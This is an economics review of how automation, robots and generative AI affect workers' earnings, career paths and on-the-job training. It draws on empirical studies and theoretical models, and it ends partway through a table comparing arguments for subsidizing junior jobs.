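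In the Netherlands, an average of 3.1% of workers became unemployed each year at firms that adopted robots at some point, compared with 4.7% at other firms. But when Acemoglu and colleagues compared the same firms before and after adoption, robots had no clear effect on the average worker's chance of staying employed. Nearly all of the 1.6-point gap therefore seems to come from differences between the firms and their workers, not from the robots.

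Battisti and colleagues adjusted for education, contract type, firm size and industry, but these don't capture how able a worker is or how well a firm is managed. They acknowledge that other factors may influence the result and describe it as an association. The result also concerns young people whom automated firms chose to hire, so older staff whose work the machines took over could still have suffered losses.

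### Twenty-eight years in a declining occupation

Five years is too short to tell whether a displaced worker ever catches up. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) grouped Swedish workers by their occupation in 1985 and added up their earnings from 1986 to 2013. They used American employment figures to identify declining occupations, mainly those that had shrunk by at least a quarter since the mid-1980s, and checked that the same occupations had also done badly in Sweden.

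This approach groups people by the occupation they started in, so it includes those who left early. A study of people who were still typists in 2013 would miss those who had become office managers.

People who started in declining occupations earned about 5% less over the 28 years than people of similar age, education, income and location, and about 2% less than people in similar occupations and industries. These losses equal between seven and 17 months' average pay, spread over most of a career. The absolute losses were likely smaller, because workers in other occupations probably gained from new technology.

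People who had been in the bottom third of their occupation's pay range did much worse, losing 8–11%, or between two and three years' pay. A simple theory would predict the opposite. Suppose typing jobs start to disappear, and typists can freely become cashiers. The best typists should lose more than the worst, because they were earning more from a skill that no longer pays, and most of them will be only ordinary cashiers.

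Edin and colleagues conclude that workers lose out when they change occupation, but lose less if they will be good at the new work. A capable typist might find another job in a few weeks, while a weaker one may spend months looking or stay in typing as the pay gets worse. Their model fits the data even better when it includes involuntary job loss. In that version, well-paid workers leave a shrinking occupation by choice, and the lowest-paid leave when they have to.

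Employment fell by 1–2% over the period, less than earnings did. For someone who would otherwise have worked for 25 of the 28 years, a 2% loss is six months. About a third of the lost time was spent unemployed and just under a tenth retraining, which for that person would be roughly two months of unemployment and less than three weeks of courses. Middle-aged workers also retired slightly earlier.

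Edin and colleagues cite evidence that Swedish retraining programs raise earnings, and suggest that these programs helped keep losses low. The programs can't have been the whole reason, because a similar but less precise analysis of American workers also found modest average losses.

These losses are generally smaller than those after mass layoffs. An occupation can shrink for years through retirement and reduced hiring, without anyone losing a job, whereas a plant closure can put hundreds of people in one town out of work at once, all competing for the same few vacancies. Losses in Sweden were also larger during recessions, when there were fewer jobs to move to.

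### When the old occupation asks for new skills

Technology can also hurt workers in occupations that aren't shrinking. Seegmiller and co-authors distinguish two ways technology displaces people: by taking over their tasks and by requiring skills they don't have. A payroll department might employ as many clerks as before but expect new hires to build automated reports.

Americans who lose jobs in fast-changing occupations suffer larger pay cuts. Braxton and Taska argue that this is because new vacancies in their old occupation require skills they lack, so they move to occupations that still use their skills but pay less.

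Suppose Omar loses his job as a payroll clerk, which paid $25 an hour. Payroll work has changed and now requires skills he doesn't have, so he becomes a hotel receptionist at $19. With those skills, he could have found another payroll job at $24. Of the $6 drop in his hourly pay, $1 is the ordinary cost of starting again with a new employer and $5 comes from having to change occupation. If payroll work had not changed, he would have lost only the $1.

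In this example, Omar could recover most of his loss by learning to build the reports. If software had taken over the whole payroll job, learning this would not help, and he would have to train for a different occupation.

### The telephone operators

Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied one of the most complete cases of automation on record. In 1920, telephone operator was among the most common jobs for young American women. Operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Over the next two decades, AT&T replaced them with mechanical switches in more than half of its network, usually one city at a time. The researchers compared cities that had automated with similar cities that hadn't yet.

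The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as telephone operators fell by 50–80% soon after a city automated its telephone service, and it never recovered. Only about 2% of young working women were operators at a time, but few stayed long in the job, so automation may have removed an entry-level opening for 10–15% of some age groups over time.

Women who grew up after the switch to mechanical exchanges were still just as likely to have a job as earlier groups. More of them became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers, at similar or slightly lower wages. Feigenbaum and Gross report in the 2024 version of their paper that some of this work was in new categories. Employers seem to have found new work for young women who would once have become telephone operators. Cheaper phone calls did not create these jobs, since mechanical switching had only a modest effect on prices. Women found replacement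 work less easily in manufacturing cities and during the Depression.

The women who were already operators did worse. The researchers followed them from one census to the next, using family trees from a genealogy website to identify those who had married and changed their names. They compared the operators with working women of the same age and family situation, many of them neighbors. Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were less likely to be working. Those who had jobs had more often moved to lower-paid occupations, although some had found other work in the telephone industry. Older operators were especially likely to have left the workforce.

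Many young women of the time stopped working when they married, regardless of automation, which limited the total loss. Women who had hoped to make a career of the work lost the most.

### Older workers and generative AI

Researchers have only a few years of data on generative AI, so they can't yet measure long-run losses, but they can check whether people in exposed occupations have become more likely to drop out of work. Sanzenbacher (2026), in *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, did this for Americans aged 55 and over. He used the monthly CPS to check whether people who had a job were still working a year later. They entered the survey between 2014 and April 2025. He left out those whose second interview fell between March 2020 and December 2021, when the pandemic would have distorted the results.

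Before ChatGPT's release, older people in occupations exposed to AI were less likely than others to stop working. Each additional standard deviation of exposure reduced the chance by 0.55 percentage points, after adjusting for education, pay and other characteristics. Since then, that reduction has shrunk by 0.50 points, to almost nothing. The table gives the model's predictions for four occupations.

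| Occupation | Not working a year later, before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Painters | 13.5% | 13.7% |
| Maintenance and repair workers | 12.3% | 13.4% |
| Accountants and auditors | 9.9% | 12.1% |
| Computer programmers | 8.7% | 11.1% |

These figures apply one average effect to each occupation's exposure score, so they aren't separate evidence about programmers or accountants. But they show that even after a large proportional increase, older programmers would be more likely than painters to stay in work.

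Each standard deviation of exposure raised the probability of being unemployed by 0.28 percentage points, but raised the probability of calling oneself retired by only 0.02 points. The estimate for leaving the labor force altogether was also 0.28 points, but it could easily be due to chance. Some older workers may therefore have stopped looking for a job without describing themselves as retired.

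Slower re-employment among older office workers could produce the same figures as a wave of layoffs. The survey method counts someone who loses a job in March and finds another in June as working throughout. Suppose 40 out of 1,000 older workers lose their jobs in a year, and 20% of those, or eight people, are still unemployed at the next interview. If finding work becomes harder and the 20% rises to 27%, there will be about 11 (10.8 before rounding), even though no more people lost their jobs. That is an increase of 0.28 percentage points among the 1,000 workers, the same as Sanzenbacher's estimate.

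Other evidence favors this explanation. Ahn and Carollo found that the rate of job loss in exposed occupations had hardly diverged from the rate in other occupations, while unemployed people from the most affected group had become less likely to find work. Azar and colleagues found no clear rise in persistent non-employment in office industries, but they relied on résumés, which older people who have stopped working may never update.

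Sanzenbacher advises caution about his results because he measures exposure to AI, not actual use, and some results meet only a 10% standard of statistical significance instead of the usual 5%. Government cuts to research spending may also have hurt exposed occupations. On the other hand, the boom in AI companies may be creating jobs for older programmers that will not last, which would hide some of the damage from AI.

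### Whether retraining pays

Age affects how much a displaced worker can gain from retraining. Suppose a year's course costs $40,000 in fees and lost pay, and the new occupation pays $4,000 a year more than the best job available without it. Leaving interest aside, the course takes ten years to pay for itself. Ruth could finish at 44 and then earn the higher pay for about 20 years. A 60-year-old colleague would probably retire before breaking even, so she might sensibly take a worse job or stop working. The Dutch and Swedish studies both found somewhat earlier retirement, which is consistent with this reasoning.

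The Pension Research Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Older Workers* describes older workers as better placed, on average, than younger ones to benefit from AI, but less able to adjust if it disrupts their jobs. For example, an experienced accountant may do very well with an AI assistant but still struggle to find work if her firm closes.

The return also depends on whether the new occupation is safe from the same software. People with savings can search for longer or choose a longer course, while others have to take the first job they can get. Swedish workers spent little time in retraining, which suggests that most of those who adapted changed jobs and learned as they went. This is harder when employers are hiring few people.

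### What may be different about generative AI

The generation after the telephone operators found work largely because other office jobs were growing. Typing and secretarial work needed many of the same abilities, and mechanical switches couldn't do that work. Generative AI can do part of the work of telephone staff, typists and secretaries at the same time. Its effects may be closer to what happened in cities and years when replacement jobs were scarce and displacement outweighed the creation of new work.

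In the 1920s and 1930s, automation hurt women already working as telephone operators most, while the next generation found other jobs. With generative AI, the clearest decline so far is among young people trying to enter exposed occupations, and most experienced staff have stayed in their jobs. Cities replaced their switchboards all at once, but a firm that introduces AI gradually can shrink a department by not replacing people who leave. If AI starts to take over whole jobs quickly, existing staff could fare as badly as the operators did.

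In Sweden, the lowest earners in each declining occupation lost the most, whereas AI exposure is highest in well-paid work. Better-educated people may find it easier to learn something new, but they have more pay to lose, and Koca found that finance and computing are costly fields to leave. The Swedish losses therefore can't simply be applied to accountants.

Dutch and Swedish workers also had strong protections. Until 2016, a Dutch worker could receive unemployment benefits for up to 38 months. In Germany, where firms had good reasons to keep their staff, robots made factory workers more likely to stay at their plant. Similar technology could lead to more dismissals in a country where dismissing workers is cheap.

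The Dutch results on automation and computers are also hard to apply to generative AI, because it can resemble either one. When a clerk uses it to draft letters, it resembles a computer, and past evidence would suggest little loss to existing staff. Past evidence would suggest lower earnings if it answers customers without her, as an automated checkout does. The Dutch method will also be hard to repeat, because it identified automation by jumps in spending, and many firms adopt AI through cheap subscriptions or free accounts. A company might hand over half of its customer service to software without such a jump.

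The speed of change may matter more than any of these differences. In separate research, Feigenbaum and Gross studied why AT&T took nearly a century to automate its switchboards. The company had built its system around operators, so it had to redesign much of its business before machines could replace them. At first, automation was profitable only in large markets. Office clerks' work is similarly connected to other people's, and firms could take years to reorganize it, during which some staff would retire and others would find new jobs. But AI can help with the redesign, which mechanical switches could not, so the delay may be much shorter this time.

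## The long-run earnings value of a career path

People who keep their jobs and pay can still lose future earnings to automation if it eliminates a better job they would have had later. UCLA Anderson Review's *Think Your Job Is Safe From Robots?*, an article about research by Petrova and colleagues, gives the example of a machine-parts factory that installs welding robots. The welders lose their jobs, and most studies of automation would count their lost earnings. Less skilled workers on the same line keep their jobs at the same pay, but some of them would have trained as welders and now can't. In this example, the harm also spreads to other employers, because factory workers who see no future there apply for jobs elsewhere and compete for promotions that people at those firms expected to get.

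Pay statistics would not show the line workers' loss at first, because nobody's wage has changed. A comparison of pay within each occupation might never show it. To measure the loss, researchers need to put a value on the later jobs that a worker's current job leads to.

### Career value

Petrova and colleagues call this an occupation's *career value*. It is the expected present value of earnings from the occupation, including the later jobs it tends to lead to:

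*C*<sub>o</sub> = *W*<sub>o</sub> + β Σ<sub>p</sub> π<sub>o→p</sub> *C*<sub>p</sub>

Here *W*<sub>o</sub> is a year's pay in occupation *o*, and π<sub>o→p</sub> is the probability that someone in *o* this year will be in occupation *p* next year. The sum covers every occupation, including *o*, because most people stay in the same occupation. The discount factor β is the value today of a dollar received in a year, which is below 1 because people prefer to have money sooner.

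The career value of an occupation depends on the career values of the occupations it can lead to. A clerk's job is worth more if it leads to senior clerk, and more still if senior clerks often become finance managers. It might therefore be sensible to choose a badly paid first job for the jobs it can lead to.

The following illustration has only two jobs. The junior job pays 40 a year and the senior job pays 80, in thousands of dollars. Anyone who reaches the senior job keeps it forever. With a discount factor of 0.95, the senior job is worth 80/(1 − 0.95) = 1,600. If a junior's yearly chance of promotion is *q*, the junior job is worth

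*J* = 40 + 0.95[*q* × 1,600 + (1 − *q*)*J*]

which gives

*J* = (40 + 1,520*q*)/(0.05 + 0.95*q*)

When *q* falls from 10% to 7%, *J* falls from about 1,324 to 1,257, a loss of 5%, although neither wage changes. The average wait for promotion grows from ten years to just over 14. The next table compares this with two pay cuts that would cost the junior about as much.

| Change | Value of the junior job |
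|---|---|
| None | 1,324 |
| Chance of promotion falls from 10% to 7% | 1,257 |
| Senior pay falls from 80 to 75 | 1,259 |
| Junior pay falls from 40 to 30 | 1,255 |

Slower promotion costs the junior as much as a permanent 25% pay cut in her current job, but a survey of juniors' current earnings would show only the pay cut.

### From résumés to local career values

To apply the formula to real occupations, Petrova and colleagues estimated the probabilities from about 19 million American résumés covering 2000 to 2017. For each pair of occupations, they counted how many people in the first were in the second a year later, ignoring jobs that lasted under six months. They weighted the résumés to match the ages of the American workforce and used official average pay for each occupation and state.

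They then adjusted the probabilities for each of 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people live and work. If an area had twice the national share of nurses, they treated a move into nursing as twice as likely there, relative to other moves. An area's career value is the average across its occupations, weighted by how many people work in each.

The career value calculation uses a discount factor of 0.85, so a dollar earned ten years from now counts for 20 cents, compared with 60 cents at 0.95. About 80% of the weight falls on the first ten years, so career values are far below actual lifetime earnings. The average career value in 2000 was $230,957, equivalent to a steady income of about $35,000 a year.

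Petrova and colleagues chose a low discount factor to avoid exaggerating the importance of future moves. This reduces the losses in dollars, but not always in percentages. In the two-job illustration, using a discount factor of 0.85 raises the loss due to slower promotion from 5.1% to 5.7%. Most juniors are promoted eventually, so a delay causes a larger proportional loss when the distant future is given less weight.

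### Fewer upward moves since 2000

Career values hardly grew between 2000 and 2016. The average rose to $233,025 in 2008, then slipped to $232,874 in 2016 (all in 2000 dollars). Higher pay alone would have raised the average by $16,100 over the whole period, but worse career paths lowered it by $12,500, and smaller changes made up the rest of the difference. Worse paths had already lowered the average by $5,800 by 2008, so the recession that followed can't have caused all of the decline in career paths.

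The résumés show the same trend more directly. Petrova and colleagues compared five-year periods starting in 2000, 2005 and 2010. Over time, fewer people ended a period in an occupation that paid at least 10% more than their starting occupation had paid, and more ended up with similar or lower pay. Slower wage growth could explain part of this, since the measure includes people who stayed in one occupation, but the pattern was similar among those who switched. Production workers who changed occupation were also less likely to go into management or engineering in 2016 than in 2004.

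As a check, the researchers looked at men aged 20 to 64 in the Current Population Survey. Occupational switches also became less common there, as did yearly increases of more than 2% in the average real pay of a man's occupation.

### The effect of robots

To find out whether robots contributed, Petrova and colleagues compared areas with different exposure to them, using a method like the one Dauth and colleagues used in Germany. They predicted each area's exposure from its mix of industries in 1990 and the robots each industry added between 2004 and 2016, using only the part of American adoption that matched adoption in eight European countries.

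Each additional robot per 1,000 workers reduced the local career value by $3,360, or about 1.5% of its average in 2000. The uncertainty range is roughly $2,600 to $4,100. Changes in the local mix of jobs explain almost none of this loss. The table splits the loss into lower pay and worse career paths, and divides each part between a worker's current occupation and those she might move into later.

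| Effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers | Current occupation | Later occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Lower pay | −$630 | −$1,400 |
| Changed career paths | +$210 | −$1,390 |
| Both changing together | −$30 | −$100 |
| **Total** | **−$440** | **−$2,890** |

(Figures may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Lower pay accounts for about three-fifths of the loss and career paths for just over a third. Only $630 of the roughly $3,300 comes from lower pay in people's current occupations, and most of the loss is in jobs they don't have yet. The $210 gain is a bad sign, because it means people spend more of their careers in their current occupation instead of moving to a better one.

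Most of the decline came from moves between firms rather than within them. This fits the idea of a job ladder that workers climb by changing employers. However, robots and the other technologies of this period may have worked differently from generative AI.

Robots probably explain only a small part of the national decline in the value of career paths. The average area added about 1.4 robots per 1,000 workers. If each additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered that value by $1,170, robots account for about $1,700 of the $12,500 decline, or about an eighth. This estimate assumes that robots had no effect on areas without them, which comparing areas can't confirm.

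The loss was concentrated in areas with a lot of manufacturing, where it was $3,510 per robot. In other areas, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out either a large loss or a large gain.

### Experience, education and sex

Petrova and colleagues also calculated career values separately for different groups of workers.

| Loss per additional robot per 1,000 workers | Total | From lower pay | From career paths |
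|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 years of experience | $1,980 | $2,390 | None detected |
| 6–10 years | $3,530 | $1,910 | $1,400 |
| 11–20 years | $4,500 | $2,490 | $2,100 |
| More than 20 years | $2,940 | $2,410 | $500 |
| No college degree | $3,780 | $2,180 | $1,460 |
| College degree | $3,560 | $2,380 | $1,190 |
| Women | $2,420 | $2,030 | $440 (not significant) |
| Men | $3,570 | $2,160 | $1,480 |

(The total also includes a small effect from pay and paths changing together.)

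Every group lost about the same from lower pay, but the effect on career paths varied a lot. People with 11 to 20 years of experience lost the most. The researchers suggest this is because beginners can change direction more easily and the most experienced people are harder to replace. Pinar Yildirim, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that the problem often looks like "a missing middle rung of the career ladder", with fewer moves from junior roles into supervision and management.

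The result for beginners may be too optimistic. Each experience group has its own estimated transition rates, and its career value seems to assume that its members will keep moving at those rates. If so, the beginners' figure leaves out the narrower paths they will face once they have six or 11 years of experience. The figure also excludes people who never got a job.

Education made little difference to the loss, which was $220 larger for people without degrees, a gap well within the margin of error. Petrova and colleagues (2025) conclude that low-skilled workers suffered more, but their later summary for the Brookings Institution, *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026), describes the declines as statistically similar. The later description is closer to their estimates.

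Men's total loss was about 1.5 times women's, almost entirely because of career paths. The margins of error overlap, so the true difference could be much smaller. Men were more likely to work in manufacturing, which is one plausible reason for the gap.

### Management jobs and further education

Women did worse than men in one respect, demotion from management. Petrova and colleagues followed people who had worked in a management occupation before 2006 and counted them as demoted if they no longer did from 2014 onward. This definition includes people who changed employers or left management by choice. For each unit of robot exposure, women were about 0.4 percentage points more likely than men to have been demoted. Graduates were slightly less likely than others to leave management, though this result is only marginally significant.

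In areas more exposed to robots, people who weren't managers in the early period were relatively more likely to become managers if they had more years of work experience, or if they listed software skills or general skills such as leadership. People with specialized skills were less likely to become managers. Carpanelli and colleagues found a similar advantage for people with broad skills in more recent data.

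Women were also about 0.4 percentage points more likely than men to complete a further qualification for each unit of exposure. This extra education probably explains little of why women lost less overall despite more demotions, although Petrova and colleagues suggest it as a possible reason. Women's career values fell by $1,150 less than men's, so if the extra 0.4% of women accounted for the whole gap, each of them would have to gain about $300,000, which is more than the average career value.

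These comparisons show only how groups differed within the same areas, so women may have studied more because of robots, or men may have studied less. A separate analysis found that worse career prospects discourage education in general. The researchers predicted changes in each area's career values from changes in the same occupations more than 100 miles away. Where career values rose by one standard deviation, about $15,000, the share of people getting a higher education rose by 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, the loss in career value from one more robot per 1,000 workers would reduce the share by about a quarter of a percentage point.

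When career values fall, some people seem to retrain to protect their own careers, while others seem to see less reason to pay for college because the jobs it leads to are worth less.

### How reliable the estimates are

Résumés over-represent office workers, which is a potential problem for a study of factory robots. However, Petrova and colleagues only need the moves out of each occupation to be typical, even if the number of people in it is not. The household survey shows a similar decline, which supports the trend but doesn't test the effect of robots.

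The measure of local career paths is a bigger concern. It starts from national transition rates and adjusts them for the jobs in each area. If production workers across the country found it harder to become managers, career values would fall most where production work is common, and those areas also tend to have the most robots. The whole decline could then look like an effect of robots even if something else was hurting production workers nationally.

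The researchers partly address this by comparing areas with similar shares of manufacturing. When they also adjusted for routine work and competition from Chinese imports, the loss per robot was almost unchanged, at $3,370. They also found that in areas more exposed to robots, moves to better-paid occupations became less common and moves to worse-paid ones more common. This is a more direct test if, as seems likely, they counted the moves made in each area.

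These changes were small, at about 0.06 standard deviations per robot in each direction. The paper and the UCLA article report them as changes of around 6%, but that doesn't mean that 6% of upward moves disappeared.

Using data on European robot adoption helps only if the industries that automated in Europe weren't also in trouble in America for other reasons. Car making, which uses a lot of robots, had a severe crisis in 2008 and 2009. But the estimated loss was already large between 2004 and 2008, at $3,810 per robot, so the crisis can't explain all of it. The Brookings summary of the research also describes industry mix as an "imperfect proxy" for where firms actually installed robots.

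The formula assumes that today's pay and transition rates will last. Petrova and colleagues argue that this reasonably reflects what workers expect, since people judge their prospects by what happens to those around them. But the assumption can greatly exaggerate the loss from a temporary problem. In the two-job illustration, if the chance of promotion fell from 10% to 7% for five years and then recovered, the junior would lose 31, compared with 67 if the fall were permanent. The $3,360 is therefore an estimate of how much prospects have worsened, not a measured loss over anyone's career.

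The formula also uses the same pay and chance of promotion for everyone in an occupation. A newly appointed manager is assumed to earn the average manager's pay, and a clerk who has been passed over for 20 years is assumed to have the same chance of promotion as a promising newcomer. The separate estimates by experience only partly solve this. The main estimates leave out time in unemployment, but the reported results are similar when it is included.

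The estimates have been fairly stable across versions. An earlier draft, *Automation, Career Values, and Political Preferences*, used about 16 million résumés and estimated the loss per robot at $3,900 for 2004–2008 and $2,480 for 2008–2016. The 2025 version's estimates, with extra adjustments, are $3,810 and $2,620. The 2026 summary repeats the 2025 version's main result.

### Applying the measure to generative AI

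Petrova and colleagues say their method can't identify the effects of AI, but they propose using career value to track them. Researchers could watch for changes in how workers move between occupations before those changes show up as job losses.

To estimate AI's effect on career values, researchers would first need transition rates from after ChatGPT's release for each occupation, and preferably for each level of experience. They could then calculate new career values, but would still have to separate the effect of AI from the effects of interest rates, remote work and everything else that affected office jobs after 2022. European robot adoption worked as a predictor because industries adopted robots at very different rates. There is no obvious equivalent for chatbots, which reached most industries and rich countries at about the same time.

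The existing results on job switching don't supply the missing evidence, because the formula depends on where people went. The relative fall in moves between employers that Azar and colleagues found in exposed office jobs is about as large as the fall from 10% to 7% in the illustration, but many of those moves may have been sideways.

Researchers would also have to include people looking for their first job. If firms hire fewer junior clerks but promote the ones they have at the usual rate, the career value of a clerk's job doesn't change, but the people who would otherwise have been hired lose all of that value.

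Career values are also less reliable when transition rates change quickly. Calculating one from 2026 job moves would mean assuming that AI will affect jobs in 2040 as it does now, and leaving out occupations that don't exist yet.

No study seems to have estimated how generative AI has changed the long-run earnings value of career paths. The closest is *Exposure to Artificial Intelligence and Occupational Mobility*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Cazzaniga, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2024). They used surveys that follow people in Britain and Brazil for a year, and stopped at 2019 to avoid the pandemic. They divided occupations exposed to AI into those where it is likely to help workers and those where it is more likely to replace them. The second group includes many jobs that graduates do early in their careers. In both countries, graduates in their 20s and 30s often moved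 from the second group to the first, usually for higher pay.

Cazzaniga and colleagues then calculated how lifetime earnings would change in several hypothetical scenarios. If workers in the occupations at risk became unemployed, average earnings would fall more in Brazil than in Britain, because those jobs pay relatively better there. In both countries, people without degrees would lose more than graduates. If AI instead raised pay in the occupations it helps, graduates would gain the most, especially in Britain. These projections are based on career moves made before AI was in wide use, so they show which careers depend on vulnerable jobs, not how AI has affected them.

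Heck, Muro and colleagues (2026), in *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs*, identified similar stepping-stone jobs for Americans without four-year degrees. More than 15 million of these workers are in jobs highly exposed to AI. Nearly 11 million of those are in "Gateway" occupations, which have helped people build skills and move into better-paid work. Their next step could be at risk, but the count doesn't measure how much they would lose.

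## Automating junior work and the supply of experienced workers

Ruth became a senior accounts clerk eight years after she started work. If firms hire fewer beginners in 2026, the resulting shortage of senior clerks will not appear until about 2034, and any extra beginners hired then would need another eight years to fill it.

If senior clerks become scarce, their pay should rise, which would make young people want the training and give firms a reason to provide it. Anyone who expects a lasting shortage has to explain why this would not prevent it. Several recent models offer explanations, and they disagree about whether governments should intervene.

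### Lower pay now, higher pay later

Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, get a shortage even though the labor market in their model works perfectly. People work for two periods. They can spend both in a "traditional" sector that pays 1 per period and requires no experience. Or they can join a "modern" sector, doing junior tasks in the first period and senior tasks in the second. Only people who have done the junior tasks can do the senior ones. The modern sector produces

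*Y* = *S*<sup>α</sup>(*J* + *k*)<sup>1−α</sup>

where *S* is senior labor, *J* is junior labor and *k* is junior work done by machines. The senior share α is above one half, so experience pays. The two kinds of work complement each other, which means that extra junior work makes seniors more productive, whether people or machines do it.

A unit of machine work costs χ. In the long run there are as many juniors as seniors, and without automation a junior earns 1 − α and a senior earns α. Once χ drops below 1 − α, no firm will pay a junior more than the machine costs. Pay is therefore

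*w*<sub>J</sub> = min{χ, 1 − α}

*w*<sub>S</sub> = α[(1 − α)/*w*<sub>J</sub>]<sup>(1−α)/α</sup>

Suppose α is 0.6 and the machine's cost falls from 0.40 to 0.36. Junior pay falls from 0.40 to 0.36, and senior pay rises from 0.60 to 0.6 × (0.40/0.36)<sup>2/3</sup>, or about 0.644. The two changes nearly cancel out over a whole career, and total pay rises from 1 to 1.004.

But the raise comes later than the cut, so its present value depends on the interest rate. Let the interest factor *R* be the amount a person must repay next period for each unit borrowed now. If *R* is 1.5, or about 2% a year over a 20-year period, the present value of the modern career falls from 0.40 + 0.60/1.5 = 0.80 to 0.36 + 0.644/1.5 = 0.789.

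People differ in how productive they would be in the modern sector, and their pay there is proportional to their productivity ψ. Someone joins if

ψ(*w*<sub>J</sub> + *w*<sub>S</sub>/*R*) ≥ 1 + 1/*R*

With *R* at 1.5, the right-hand side is 1.667. A young woman with a productivity of 2.1 values the modern career at 1.68 before automation, so she joins. After automation, its value to her falls to 1.657, so she chooses the traditional sector instead.

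Her choice reduces the economy's output, because before automation she would have produced 2.1 over her two periods in the modern sector, and she now produces 2. People who stay in the modern sector produce only 0.4% more, so total output falls in this example if enough people are as close to the margin as she is. Asriyan and colleagues prove that if the saving from automation is small enough, output always falls in the long run. When a machine costs almost as much as a junior, firms save almost nothing by using it. Seniors then gain almost exactly what juniors lose, and the only sizable effect is that fewer people choose the career.

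### Why large savings reverse the result

The next table extends the example to larger savings, keeping *R* at 1.5.

| Saving on junior work | Junior pay | Senior pay | Total pay | Present value | Productivity needed to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 2.08 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.644 | 1.004 | 0.789 | 2.11 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.696 | 1.016 | 0.784 | 2.13 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.843 | 1.083 | 0.802 | 2.08 |
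| 60% | 0.16 | 1.105 | 1.265 | 0.897 | 1.86 |

When machines are very cheap, each senior worker has a lot of junior work to build on. At a saving of 60%, senior pay is almost double what it was before automation, and the career attracts more people. Output can recover before the number of people entering the career does, because everyone who stays produces more.

In the full model the interest rate also changes, because people who expect high pay later want to borrow against it. Asriyan and colleagues show that small savings still reduce entry and large enough savings still raise output. But the effect on the career's value depends heavily on the interest rate. At an interest rate of zero, the 10% saving would make the career slightly more attractive. At 10% a year, the same saving cuts its present value by about 7%, compared with 1.4% in the example. They use the 10% rate when they apply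 the model to robots, because unsecured personal loans cost about that much. Many young people face such rates, but anyone who expects to live on family money or a cheap student loan would be much less put off.

### Why a fall in output can be efficient

Asriyan and colleagues prove that the outcome in their model is *Pareto efficient*, even when output falls. This means that no change could make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off.

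People who are already senior when the machines arrive do best. In the example, they earned 0.40 as juniors and now earn 0.644, or 1.044 in total. The next generation gets 1.004 and has to wait longer for most of it. The outcome is efficient only in the sense that any policy that kept output from falling would make someone worse off, such as these senior workers. Everyone who later works in the modern sector is worse off than their predecessors, and people in the traditional sector may be too, because they save and could earn less interest.

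Early statistics would also look good, because output rises at first. The economy still has all the seniors it trained before automation, and their junior help has become cheaper. Young people who avoid the modern sector initially produce more than they would have as juniors. Output falls only when those seniors retire and fewer people have the experience to replace them.

When the model also allows people to go straight into senior work with less skill, some skip the junior stage, and the loss of output can get larger. Limits on borrowing can make the loss larger or smaller. They keep some people out of careers that pay late, but they also lower interest rates, which helps those who do borrow.

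In this model, anyone who wants a junior job can get one at the going wage. That is hard to reconcile with American payroll records, in which firms cut hiring of young people while base pay hardly diverged. If beginners are applying and firms are turning them away, the explanation has to involve employers.

### When nobody pays for the training

Employers have long had a reason to train too little. A clerk who learns to spot a false invoice can take that skill to a rival that will pay her for it. The usual solution, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker, is for trainees to pay for their own training by accepting low wages while they learn.

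Garicano and Rayo study whether such an arrangement survives AI, using a model that *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes as a bargain between a master and a novice. AI reduces the gain from training by making untrained novices more productive, and increases it by making experts more productive. Suppose an untrained worker's remaining career is worth $200,000, a trained worker's is worth $260,000 and the training costs $50,000. The gain of $60,000 covers the cost. If AI raises the two values to $225,000 and $270,000, the gain shrinks to $45,000 and the training stops. If AI instead raises them to $225,000 and $290,000, the gain is $65,000 and the training continues. On this account, the end of training is not always a failure, because the training may no longer be worth its cost.

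Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, concludes that firms will automate more early-career work than is good for society. The knowledge at stake is tacit, so people learn it by working with experts rather than from a manual. In Ide's model, novices can't always pay for this learning by taking lower wages, because their pay has a floor and they can't borrow.

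For example, a beginner does work worth $28,000 in her first year but takes up $12,000 of a senior colleague's time, so the firm can afford to pay her up to $16,000. She could earn $30,000 in a shop. What she learns at the firm would add $40,000 to her later earnings in today's money, so she would accept $14,000 less in pay to learn it. But she needs $25,000 to live on, and no bank will lend her the difference. The firm buys software instead, and she misses training that would have been worth the cost.

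### Two possible futures with the same technology

Afrouzi and colleagues think the problem goes beyond any single bargain between a firm and a trainee. In their model, people start as workers, learn from the tasks they do and later become managers. Firms can use the same technology to take over workers' tasks or to help managers create new tasks, such as making new products. How fast everyone learns depends on how many tasks firms overall leave to people. Each firm is too small to affect this much, so none takes it into account. A worker can't fix the problem by accepting lower pay, because one pay cut won't change a firm's decision to automate.

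If people don't learn much on the job, or there is little scope for new tasks, the economy has only one long-run outcome, but if the potential for learning is high, it has two. In the high-learning state, wages are low, so firms automate little. Workers learn a lot and become skilled managers, who then create more tasks for the next generation. In the low-learning state, wages are higher, firms automate much more and people learn little. Total output and a new worker's expected lifetime welfare are lower than in the high-learning state. Profits are about the same in both, so workers bear almost all of the loss and employers have little reason to prefer the high-learning state.

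Cheaper technology makes the good state better, because managers can use it to create more tasks. In the bad state, it pushes learning toward zero. Afrouzi and colleagues call the endpoint a "human-capital trap", in which machines do all the entry-level work and nobody gains experience. Two countries with the same software could therefore end up in different states. The model doesn't predict which state a country will reach, and knowing the country's level of AI adoption wouldn't be enough to tell.

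This model and that of Asriyan and colleagues also imply different warning signs. In *Immiserizing Automation*, low junior pay discourages people from starting a career. In the two-state model, workers earn less in the good state than in the bad one, because low wages keep firms from automating. Junior wages could therefore rise as training collapses.

### Whether to subsidize junior jobs

The case for public money depends on which of these explanations is right.

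| Model | Why fewer people gain experience | Assumption that matters most | Effect of paying for junior training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asriyan and colleagues | Pay comes later in the career | People discount future pay | Can raise long-run output, but somebody loses |
| Garicano and Rayo | Training may add less than it costs | Master and novice can strike any deal that benefits both | Pays for training that isn't worth its cost |
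| Ide | Novices can't afford to pay for training | A floor on pay, and no loans | Can make training possible that is worth its cost |
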